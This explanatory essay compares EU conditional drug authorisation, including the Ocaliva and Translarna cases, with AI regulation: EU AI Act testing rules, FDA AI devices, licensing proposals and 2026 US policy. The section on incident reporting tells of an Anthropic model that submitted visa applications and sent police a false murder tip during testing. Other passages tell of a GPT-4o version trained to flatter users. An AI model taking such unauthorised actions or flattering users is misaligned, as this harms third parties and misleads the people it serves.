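The European Medicines Agency's committee for human medicines assesses each drug and gives an opinion. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then makes the binding decision. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) opens the conditional route to drugs for life-threatening or seriously debilitating diseases, for rare diseases and for public health emergencies. The committee may recommend such a drug on incomplete clinical data if it finds that:

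1. the drug's benefits outweigh its risks on the existing evidence;
2. the company will probably be able to supply the missing data;
3. the drug meets an unmet medical need, either because no satisfactory treatment exists or because it is much better than the existing ones;
4. the benefit to public health of selling the drug now outweighs the risk of doing so before the data are complete.

The fourth condition concerns timing. A drug that meets the first condition might still fail the fourth if, for instance, full results were only a few months away.

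The second condition makes companies plan for the difficulty recruiting patients that has slowed many American trials. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the scientific application and the practical arrangements* (2016) requires a company to show that its studies will remain feasible once patients can get the drug on prescription. The committee can reject a drug if it doesn't expect the studies to finish in time. The early evidence can be much the same as in the United States, such as tumour shrinkage instead of longer survival.

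Each authorisation carries *specific obligations*, which are studies that the company must complete by published deadlines. The company must tell patients in the package leaflet that the authorisation is conditional. The authorisation lasts one year, and the company must apply for renewal six months before it expires. In the application, it reports how many patients have joined each study, what side effects they have had and what delays it expects. The committee has 90 days to give its opinion. It may extend a deadline only for unforeseeable reasons, and only if keeping the drug on sale still does more good than harm. Once the company has met its obligations, the committee can recommend a standard authorisation, which is valid for five years.

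### Who has to act

| Situation | US accelerated approval | EU conditional authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| The company does nothing | The approval stands, though the company may face penalties | The authorisation lapses at the end of the year |
| The company files on time and the authorities do nothing | The approval stands | The authorisation stands |
| The authorities want the drug off the market | The FDA must propose withdrawal and answer the company's objections | The Commission must refuse renewal or revoke the authorisation |

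Under the regulation, once a company has applied for renewal on time, its authorisation remains valid until the Commission decides, however long that takes. The regulation's stated reason is that drugs should leave the market only on grounds of public health. This is sensible, since patients should not lose a treatment because officials have fallen behind. But it means that a drug leaves the market automatically at the expiry date only if the company fails to apply on time.

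The yearly renewal shifts the burden of proof to the company. In the United States, the FDA has to build a case against a drug, whereas in Europe the company has to show every year that the balance of benefit and risk is still favourable. If the company has neglected its studies, the committee may conclude that the balance is unconfirmed. The European drug industry's trade body, EFPIA (2015), listed the yearly renewal among the features it wanted changed.

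### The record since 2006

By the end of 2023 the Commission had granted 89 conditional authorisations, 42 of them in the previous four years, according to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*. Detailed results exist for two groups of these drugs. The European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation* covers every drug authorised this way in the first ten years. Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, followed the cancer drugs authorised later.

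| | All drugs, 2006 to mid-2016 | Cancer drugs, 2017 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Status on | 30 June 2016 | 31 March 2025 |
| Granted | 30 | 26 |
| Converted to standard authorisation | 11 | 10 |
| Still conditional | 17 | 14 |
| Withdrawn by the company | 2 | 1 |
| Ended after a negative opinion | 0 | 1 |

The two early withdrawals were pandemic flu vaccines, which their makers gave up for commercial reasons, so for ten years no conditional drug was removed from the European market for failing. The only cancer drug later removed for that reason was belantamab mafodotin, a multiple myeloma treatment that the Commission had authorised in August 2020. At the yearly review, the committee recommended against renewing it. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues date its removal to December 2023, so the review ended patients' exposure before the last of the drug's obligations was due.

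The yearly expiry date on European conditional authorisations has not led to many removals. In the United States, nearly a fifth of early-approved cancer uses had been withdrawn by August 2024, but this does not prove that Europe is more lenient. The American figures go back to 1992, so more of those drugs have had time to fail, and the European committee may have turned away weaker drugs at the start. In the first ten years, 22 drugs considered for conditional authorisation did not get it. Among the later European cancer drugs, only seven had been on sale for more than five years by March 2025, too few for a useful comparison. Five of those had converted to standard authorisation and two were still conditional.

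The ten cancer drugs that converted took a median of about 2.6 years. That figure leaves out the slower drugs still waiting. Allowing for them, Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues estimated a median of 4.46 years until conversion or removal. Much of the wait was planned. For nine of the 26 drugs, the last study was due more than five years after authorisation, and for one of these, larotrectinib, seven and a half years after. A conditional authorisation legally lasts one year, but everyone involved expects several renewals, and the committee can hardly refuse one for lack of data that are not yet due.

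In the scheme's first ten years, the agency extended deadlines less often than the American record might suggest. About 70% of obligations needed no extension, according to PharmTech's *Conditional Marketing Authorization Has Positive Impact in Europe*. The agency extended the deadlines for 11 of 87 obligations by more than a year and made major changes to the scope of three. Companies submitted 20 of 61 sets of data more than a month early. But a study that meets an extended deadline can count as on time in Europe, whereas the FDA usually measures progress against the original timetable.

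Among the later cancer drugs, four of the 14 still conditional in March 2025 had passed their last listed deadline, one by three years. Six of the ten that had converted to standard authorisation did so seven to fifteen months after the deadline. Regulators must have spent some of that time assessing the results, so these delays do not show that the studies themselves were late.

### Ocaliva: revoked, restored and revoked again

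Ocaliva (obeticholic acid) treats primary biliary cholangitis, an autoimmune disease that gradually destroys the bile ducts and can lead to liver failure. The Commission authorised it conditionally in 2016 for patients who needed more than the standard first treatment, and it was the only approved drug for them, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

On 27 June 2024 the committee recommended revoking Ocaliva's authorisation. Euronews' *EU court halts Commission's ban on drug for rare liver disease* (2024) reports that the committee had found no significant benefit over a placebo in preventing death or disease progression in early-stage patients. It concluded that the benefits no longer outweighed the risks. The Commission agreed on 30 August. Advanz Pharma, which sells the drug, went to court, and on 4 September the president of the EU's General Court suspended the revocation. About 7,000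 patients were taking Ocaliva at the time, and the suspension also let new patients start, according to BioWorld's *Advanz wins stay, keeps PBC drug Ocaliva on Europe market for now*. The president lifted the suspension on 26 November, and the revocation took effect immediately.

Patients protested that they needed Ocaliva when their first treatment failed. pharmaphorum's *Advanz Pharma's bid to keep Ocaliva on EU market fails* likewise describes them as left without a second option. Lacking an alternative is a good reason to accept uncertainty about a drug, as people with AIDS did when they took ddI, but a weaker reason to keep one after researchers have compared it with a placebo and found no significant benefit.

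To get the revocation suspended, Advanz Pharma had to show that the revocation threatened serious and irreparable harm, that its legal case looked sound at first sight and that the balance of interests favoured it, as the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2024) explains. Advanz later pointed out that the November order considered only the damage to the company. The court had not assessed the effect on patients or decided whether the revocation was valid, and the company's main case was still pending.

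The drug left the market five months after the committee's recommendation. Makena's removal took thirty months from the FDA's proposal, but this comparison overstates Europe's speed, because the European committee completes its review before making a recommendation and the five months therefore exclude it. The expiry date did not speed up the removal. The Commission requested a special review and then revoked the authorisation, so the authorities had to take the initiative, as the FDA would have.

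### Translarna: ten years of renewals

Translarna (ataluren) is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that progressively destroys muscle. It is meant for children who have one type of genetic fault and can still walk. The Commission authorised it in July 2014 and began renewing it the following year, according to the law firm Altius' *EU General Court bars patient association from challenging medicine authorisation refusal* (2026). The evidence that it worked was uncertain from the start, and its maker, PTC Therapeutics, had to do more research.

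| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | The committee recommends against renewal, and PTC appeals |
| January 2024 | The committee confirms its opinion |
| May 2024 | The Commission sends the opinion back for another review |
| June 2024 | The committee again recommends against renewal |
| October 2024 | The committee confirms its second opinion |
| March 2025 | The Commission refuses renewal |

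Translarna stayed on sale for the eighteen months between the first negative opinion and the refusal. When the Commission sent the opinion back, it asked the committee to consider all the evidence, including patient registries and other data from ordinary use, according to Action Duchenne's *PTC Therapeutics announces European Commission returns Translarna opinion to CHMP for re-evaluation*. The request was reasonable because large trials are difficult in a rare disease. But registries, like the ddI access programme, lack a randomly chosen comparison group. The committee reviewed the extra data, consulted experts and reached the same conclusion.

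The European Medicines Agency's *Translarna* attributes the refusal to a failure to confirm that the drug was effective. PTC Therapeutics' *Update to the Duchenne Community* (2025), a letter to families, stressed the drug's safety, its benefit and the lack of other treatments. The two sides disagreed about benefit, and evidence of safety could not settle that. A conditional authorisation requires the company to prove that the drug works, and after more than ten years PTC had not done so to the committee's satisfaction.

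The day after the refusal, mothers of children with the disease founded an association in Italy, which asked the General Court to annul the decision. The court dismissed the case without considering the evidence about the drug. It held that the association was not directly and individually concerned, as EU law requires of anyone who brings such a case. The association pointed out that the court had let a patient group take part in the Ocaliva litigation, but the judges answered that supporting a company's case is different from bringing one. Altius observes that companies with money at stake can usually get a hearing, while groups that represent wider interests mostly cannot.

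Translarna remained available in some places after the refusal. The Commission said individual countries could allow continued use under two articles of EU drug law, according to Pipeline Review (2025). French ministers decided in June 2025 to stop paying for it, according to Institut de Myologie's *DMD* (2025). In the United Kingdom, which had left the EU, the National Health Service still provided it, according to the charity Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna (ataluren)*.

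### Why an expiry date does not enforce itself

An expiry date works well when a company has lost interest in its product, because the authorisation ends when the company stops applying for renewal. But if the company still wants to sell the product and people still want to buy it, an official has to end the authorisation and take the product away from people who rely on it, and there are more such people the longer the authorisation has lasted.

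Some of that reliance is medical, since patients may get worse if they stop a drug that works, and some rests on a belief that the drug is working, which nobody can check in a single patient. Parents whose son is still walking at twelve may credit Translarna, but they cannot know how he would have done without it. They also have good reason not to stop the drug to find out, because a boy who loses the ability to walk is unlikely to regain it.

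Public funding adds to the reliance on these drugs. By December 2025, Spain was paying for 22 of the 26 cancer drugs that Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues studied. The median time from authorisation to funding was 2.38 years, about two years shorter than the median time to conversion or removal. Health services were therefore making the drugs part of ordinary care while the main question about them was still unanswered.

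An expiring permission, for a drug or an AI system, needs a rule for what happens if the date arrives before the authority has decided on renewal. European law keeps the product available to everyone in the meantime. A strict rule would withdraw it from everyone, so patients would lose access because of official delays. A compromise would close the product to new users after a fixed period but let existing users continue. The revocation of Ocaliva worked similarly, since existing patients could apply to continue through special access programmes. Under the compromise, no new children would have been exposed to Translarna during its eighteen months of further review. If the drug works, though, children who needed it would also have been denied it.

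Regulators could also specify which trial result will end the permission before anyone comes to depend on the product. Under the current system, European regulators instead reassess every year whether the benefits still outweigh the risks, and a company can always respond with new data. A fixed rule would be harder for companies to contest, but it would also remove some useful drugs because of badly designed trials. The FDA had this danger in mind when it allowed Zepzelca a second trial.

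## AI released under conditions

The European Union also attaches conditions to AI systems that could do serious harm, but its strictest rules on consent apply to tests before a system goes on sale. In the United States, the FDA regulates AI that diagnoses or treats patients, but no federal statute requires a licence for general-purpose AI. Neither the EU nor the United States requires chatbot developers to run anything like a confirmatory trial after release.

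### Testing high-risk AI in Europe

The EU's AI Act classes a system as *high-risk* if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if people use it for sensitive decisions, such as hiring, school admissions, credit or policing. A company may try such a system on real people before selling it. The EU AI Act's *Article 60*, as amended in 2026, sets these conditions:

- The company submits a written plan to a national authority, which must approve it. If the authority has not answered after 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
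- The company registers the test in an EU database. Tests for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see.
- The test lasts no more than six months. The company can extend it once, by up to six months, if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- The people in the test give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can have their personal data deleted.
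- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard whatever the system decides.
- After a serious incident, the company reports it and either reduces the danger at once or suspends or ends the test. It is liable for any damage.

According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, a company testing an AI system must clearly explain the test's aim and any inconvenience it may cause before people agree to take part. The police can skip consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm participants.

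These rules meet several of van de Poel's conditions for an acceptable experiment, such as informing participants, letting them withdraw and keeping the effects reversible. They do less to ensure that anyone learns from the test. The company must report the final outcomes to the authority, but Article 60 does not require a comparison group or publication of the results.

The 2026 amendments also let member states allow tests of AI in another group of products, including road vehicles and aircraft. Most of the same safeguards apply under Art. 60a of the EU AI Act, including consent. The article omits the condition that decisions be reversible, which would make little sense for a car because a collision can't be reversed.

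### Why a test needs consent and a sale does not

Suppose a company builds software that scores job applicants. In a declared test, applicants must agree to take part, and they must be able to leave without harming their chances and to have the score set aside. Once the software is on sale, an employer has to tell applicants that it uses such a system but does not need their consent, so an applicant who objects can only apply elsewhere.

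The rationale for the difference is that before selling a high-risk system, a company must show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Consent protects people during a test, when the system has not yet passed that check. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141* states that the law's purpose is to speed up development and sale, with consent among the guarantees for the people affected. But for most of the sensitive uses, including hiring, the company carries out the check itself, and a system that passes can be used without giving applicants the choice they would have had in the test.

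Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, finds the same inconsistency well beyond this law. University researchers who experiment on people usually need ethical approval, while a private company can run a similar experiment on millions of customers without it. Mollen argues that no meaningful difference between the two cases justifies this, and that it invites evasion, because partners in a joint project can give the sensitive part to whichever has fewer duties. A company can also avoid the rules on testing by calling its experiment a launch.

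Equal treatment does not have to mean a consent form for every software update. If OpenAI had asked hundreds of millions of people for consent before restoring the old GPT-4o, the harm would have lasted longer. It would be better to base the consent requirement on how much the company still doesn't know about the risks, whatever it calls the release.

### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires a company with a high-risk system on the market to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Article 73 requires the company to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidance on post-market monitoring among the documents that the European Commission must publish.

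The monitoring required by Article 72 is closer to the side-effect reports that doctors send to drug regulators than to a confirmatory trial. Article 72 does not require a comparison with people who did not encounter the system, or set a date by which the company must show that the system does more good than harm. Hiring software could meet its accuracy target for years without anyone finding out whether it made hiring better or fairer.

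Most of the duties on high-risk systems have not begun. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
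| Older systems used by public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 (unchanged) |

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, except those used by public authorities, which must comply by 2030. A company therefore gains by launching before the deadline, when it might otherwise have run a test with volunteers. The exemption could also discourage repairs, because fixing a fault that requires a major redesign would bring the system under the full set of duties.

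### AI medical devices in the United States

American law treats software that reads scans or detects abnormal heart rhythms as a medical device, and by mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI. Nearly all took the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the *De Novo* route. Only the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually involves clinical trials.

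Developers keep retraining AI after its release, whereas an approved drug remains the same molecule. Congress addressed this in December 2022, when the spending law that reformed accelerated approval also allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one, what result each must achieve, and how the changes could affect benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

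For example, a plan might allow a stroke detector to learn from the images of a new brand of scanner, as long as it still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The maker would have to apply again to offer the detector for children. The plan controls how the device changes, but it does not show that the original device helped patients.

Evidence of how AI medical devices perform in clinical use is often limited. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public summaries of 903 devices. Only 56% reported a study of clinical performance, and just 2.4% of those studies were randomised. A good laboratory result can be enough when software only measures the size of an organ, for instance, but not when it changes which patients a doctor treats first, because a more accurate alert can still lead to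 worse decisions.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) counted 182 recalls, which affected 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation. A recall can mean a software correction, so these figures do not show how many patients were harmed, but they suggest that makers could have caught some of the faults in clinical studies before selling the devices.

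The FDA relies heavily on reports of malfunctions and injuries to find faults after release. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, concluded that this reporting system is inadequate for judging how safe AI devices are. For example, Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury involving a navigation device for sinus surgery before its maker added AI in 2021, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. The reports are unconfirmed, and surgeons may have used the device more often or reported problems more readily. The device's current owner said there was no credible evidence that the AI had caused injuries. Determining whether the AI made the device less safe would require the number of operations and a comparison group.

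The FDA regulates software according to its intended use. A chatbot that its maker sells as a treatment for depression is a medical device, but a general chatbot usually isn't, even if many depressed people ask it for help. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices based on generative AI, the agency had not authorised any.

### The proposal to license general-purpose AI

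Some people would close this gap by requiring permission for the most capable general-purpose models themselves. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI above a certain capability level and be able to revoke licences. Others have proposed an "FDA for AI".

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined that comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define *approval regulation* as a system in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and the government's permission depends at least partly on the results. They found several reasons to think this system would work poorly for the most advanced AI if lawmakers simply copied it from drug regulation.

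The licensed product would be hard to define. A drug trial tests one molecule at a stated dose, but an AI developer can change a model's training, its standing instructions or the tools it can use, and other companies can then modify it further. In April 2025 ChatGPT's behaviour changed markedly while the model kept the name GPT-4o.

Carpenter and Ezell also describe deep uncertainty about the harms, meaning that nobody can list them all or assign them sensible probabilities. That leaves a regulator without an agreed endpoint. Cancer doctors can debate whether tumour shrinkage is a good measure of benefit because they agree that patients want to live longer, but there is no comparable shared goal for a model that writes software, tutors children and comforts the bereaved. Such a model also has no defined use. One company may train it, another build it into an app and a third give the app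 to its staff, so the developer may not know who is using it or for what.

The risks can also reach people who never used the model, for instance if it helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers.

Carpenter and Ezell expect better tests, and experience with other AI rules, to make some of these problems easier, and they do not conclude that licensing is impossible. Change control plans already show that a regulator can approve a product that will change, if the changes can be measured against a defined use. The other difficulties are much stronger objections to a general verdict that a model is "safe and effective" than to a test for one specific danger, such as whether a model can break into well-defended computers.

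### The case against a licence

Licensing delays the benefits of good models as well as the harms of bad ones. People who would have used a good model in the meantime lose out, as melanoma patients would have if the FDA had held back nivolumab. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, argues that limits on release could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models.

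Licensing also favours large companies. A $10 million evaluation costs a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.05% of that revenue, but it costs a start-up with $20 million in revenue half. Established companies may therefore welcome rules that keep newcomers out. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by exempting small developers. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, based developers' duties on their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Exemptions by size make more sense for harms that depend on the number of users than for dangerous abilities, which a small company's model could also have.

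The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries instead that if a company cannot earn anything from a model until the White House approves it, the White House can demand concessions in return, including over what the model may output. This argument is stronger against approval at an official's discretion than against a licence with published standards and a right of appeal, although appeals can be slow, as the Makena case showed.

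### The position in December 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to measure the hacking abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for the most capable ones. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence.

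The dispute over whether the United States now has AI licensing in practice is mainly about what the government did in June and July. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, since the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The Center is left-leaning, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June.

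According to a legal analysis in Just Security, the order creates no licence, and the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. Both views can be right, because OpenAI had no legal duty to hold GPT-5.6 back but had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access to become the long-term default.

The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare that October, notes that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles are not independent judgements.

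The executive order provides for a check before release, aimed at hacking, but creates no duty to study users afterwards, which makes it very different from accelerated approval. The check would not have stopped the flattering version of GPT-4o.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published by the newsletter Transformer, compares the three main bills before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model.

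| Bill | Condition for release | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The model must meet safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the company, before internal or public use |
| MONITOR Act | The developer must have approval | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

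The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which neither accelerated approval nor the executive order does. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would not start until 18 months after passage, so they would begin in mid-2028 even if Congress passed it this December. That delay is longer than the 15 months OpenAI took to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model.

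### Whether anyone enforces the duties

For now, American oversight of advanced AI rests largely on companies' promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they had made in 2023. The average score was 53%, and 11 companies scored zero on the promise to protect model weights from theft. The researchers could judge only what companies had disclosed, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. In either case, a promise that outsiders can't check gives the public little protection.

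In September 2026, six companies signed a new accord with the White House that had four commitments but no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines were added in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary. They also set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company can meet the audit pledge just by hiring an auditor, as if a drug company could meet its duty by hiring a laboratory.

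The requirement to report incidents is a little stronger. In early October, Anthropic told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department during testing, one in May and 19 in August. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that officials processed none of them. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The White House responded that every AI company must disclose such incidents at once and repair the damage, and that this "is not optional". It did not say what would happen to a company that failed to do so.

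Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September, so the May application went unnoticed for about four months. A duty to report immediately covers only what a company has found, and a company that monitors its models badly will have less to report. Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects, so they order studies as well as collecting reports.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups similarly argued in a September letter to the Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep their own safety commitments. They asked for mandatory, independent audits.

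The legal duties are too new to have much of a record:

| Duty | Penalty | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU monitoring of high-risk systems | Fines | None possible for most systems, because the main duties start in December 2027 |
| EU duties on makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission's power to fine began in August 2026 |
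| California's law on frontier AI, which makes large developers publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026, too short a time to judge |
| White House accord and reporting demand | None stated | Dates set, but nothing yet due |

Regulators have so far penalised AI companies mainly under older laws. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission made DoNotPay pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The same year Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million for breaking privacy law. Penalties for false claims or misuse of data cannot make a company find out whether its product harms people.

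### A confirmatory duty for a chatbot

A legislature that wanted something closer to a confirmatory trial would have to decide five things before release. The table lists one possible set of decisions and the failure in drug regulation that each is meant to avoid.

| Element | Possible rule | Failure it is meant to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Users' loneliness and dependence after six months, plus the rate of serious harm | CD4 counts that rose without longer survival |
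| Comparison | Volunteers get the new or the previous version at random | The ddI access programme, which could not separate the drug's effect from the illness |
| Deadline | Enrolment targets, and results within nine months of release | Aduhelm's deadline almost nine years away |
| Independent assessor | The regulator chooses the assessor, who gets the raw data and follows a plan filed in advance | Tavneos, whose developer had cases judged again after seeing the first result |
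| Consequence | If results are late, no new users get the version. If harm exceeds a stated limit, the company restores the previous one | Makena and Translarna, which stayed on sale during long disputes |

A trial could not use users' ratings as its outcome, because people tend to like flattery. Loneliness and dependence are better outcomes, since psychologists have questionnaires for both. A trial needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between them. Detecting a difference of 0.05, enough to move an average user from the 50th to the 52nd percentile of loneliness, requires about 6,300 people per group, or 9,000 if 30% drop out. The company would also have to count serious events, because an average can hide severe harm to a few people. Detecting a small change in the rate of a rare event requires hundreds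 of thousands of users.

The new version would pass a comparison with the old one even if both made people equally dependent. Finding out whether the chatbot itself is harmful would require a third group who agreed to go without it for six months, and those people might not resemble the ones who rely on it most.

Companies may also replace a version before its trial ends. If the duty covered only that version, a company could escape it by releasing another, much as Biogen's trial ended when the company gave up Aduhelm. The duty should therefore cover the product and require a comparison of each major version with the last. A company that drops a version early should still have to report the data it has collected.

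A trial of this kind would not delay a launch, because it would run while the product was on sale. It would not have to burden start-ups either, because the duty to run one could begin at, say, ten million users. At that size, 18,000 volunteers would be fewer than one user in 500.

But the final row of the table depends on the company being able to withdraw what it released, and a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. A trial after release could inform users of such a model but not protect them, so the evidence would have to be gathered before release.

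## Consent compared across the cases

*Informed consent* is agreement by a person who understands the risks, is free to refuse and can withdraw. Volunteers in a chatbot trial would agree to take part and could drop out, but most people in the earlier cases had weaker protection. The table compares what people knew, what alternatives they had and whether they could leave.

| People at risk | What they knew | Alternative | Way out |
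|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS patients taking ddI before approval | Nobody had shown that it worked, and officials warned of nerve and pancreas damage | None that suited them, because AZT had failed or made them ill | Could stop, but then had no drug against the virus |
| Cancer patients on early-approved drugs | The label mentions a further trial, often without making the doubt clear | Often an older treatment | Could stop, but the cancer might have grown meanwhile |
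| ChatGPT users in April 2025 | Usually nothing, because OpenAI did not announce the changes | The version they had been using | Could stop using ChatGPT, but could not restore the old version themselves |
| Tesla drivers | The manual labels many features "beta" | Driving the car themselves | Could switch the software off |
| Pedestrians near test cars | Usually nothing | At most, another route | Only by avoiding the streets where the cars drive |

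AIDS patients had relatively good information but no good alternative. Lacking an alternative does not invalidate consent, or nobody could consent to emergency surgery. But desperate people are easier to exploit, and van de Poel notes that informed consent is usually not enough to prevent exploitation. The ddI programme reduced this danger by supplying the drug free and letting activists negotiate who could receive it.

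ChatGPT users had a good alternative and could easily have left, but this hardly protected them. They didn't know that anything had changed, so they had no reason to leave.

Tesla drivers can accept a risk for themselves but not for the cyclist in the next lane. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, argues that researchers who test technology in public places often cannot respect informed consent or the right to withdraw without severely altering the tests. The case for exposing pedestrians therefore has to rest on the cars' safety record rather than on consent.

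### What people understand when they agree

Cancer patients may misunderstand an early approval even if they read the label. In 2011 Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin reported a survey of 2,944 American adults, 39% of whom believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs. Someone who believes this and reads on the label that "continued approval may depend on a confirmatory trial" is unlikely to realise that nobody yet knows whether the drug prolongs life. A good doctor can correct the mistake. The survey did not ask about accelerated approval.

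Software users rarely read the terms they accept. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed a clause that demanded a first-born child as payment. Even a careful reader could not have learned about the April 2025 update from terms accepted months earlier.

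### Engineering as a social experiment

In the textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a social experiment, because nobody can fully predict what a new technology will do. They proposed informed consent as the main test of whether such an experiment is acceptable. If engineers cannot ask each person, Martin and Schinzinger proposed that they widely publish the information a rational person would need, in understandable form. A group representing people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk should then consent on their behalf.

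Van de Poel raises three objections:

- **Developers often cannot identify everyone affected.** For a robotaxi, the list would include next month's tourists.
- **Each person would have a veto, however large the benefit to others.** A patient who refuses a drug decides only for himself, but one resident who refused a chemical plant would decide for the whole town.
- **The necessary facts may not exist yet.** Developers cannot disclose effects that nobody has yet foreseen.

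Asking a representative group does not solve the veto problem. If the group must be unanimous, any member can still block the technology. If a majority is enough, the minority faces a risk it refused, and van de Poel doubts that this still counts as informed consent.

These objections are much stronger for cars and chemical plants than for chatbots. A chatbot company knows its account holders and can ask them. One user's refusal need not block anyone else, because the company can leave that user on the old version, at least for a while. The company can also tell users that it does not know how a new version will affect them. AIDS patients accepted ddI on similar terms. But asking users does nothing for third parties, such as the victim of a fraud that a chatbot helped to plan.

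Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, questions the comparison with experiments altogether. A scientist controls an experiment from outside, whereas a new technology often depends on laws, institutions and operators that no outsider controls. This describes a new transport system well, but it fits a chatbot update less well because OpenAI could change the model for everyone and then change it back.

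### Whether any AI release meets van de Poel's substitute

In place of individual consent, van de Poel's framework has four conditions: information, democratic approval, influence over the experiment and a way to withdraw.

ChatGPT's ordinary releases fail the condition of democratic approval because no public body voted on them. In 2025, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, which would help inform users. Users can stop using ChatGPT, although this is harder if their employer requires it. *LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen, 2025) gives workplaces and government institutions as examples of places where people cannot easily opt out of an AI test.

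The condition of influence is hard to meet, because influence in van de Poel's sense includes a say over how an experiment is set up, monitored and stopped. ChatGPT's users rate millions of answers, but this does not give them such a say, and in April 2025 OpenAI used their ratings to train a model that flattered them. A project involving the AI company Anthropic came somewhat closer by asking about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model's behaviour, which researchers then used in training. But *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the paper on the project, acknowledges that it did not cover public input into other important parts of AI development. Participants had no say in whether the company should release the model.

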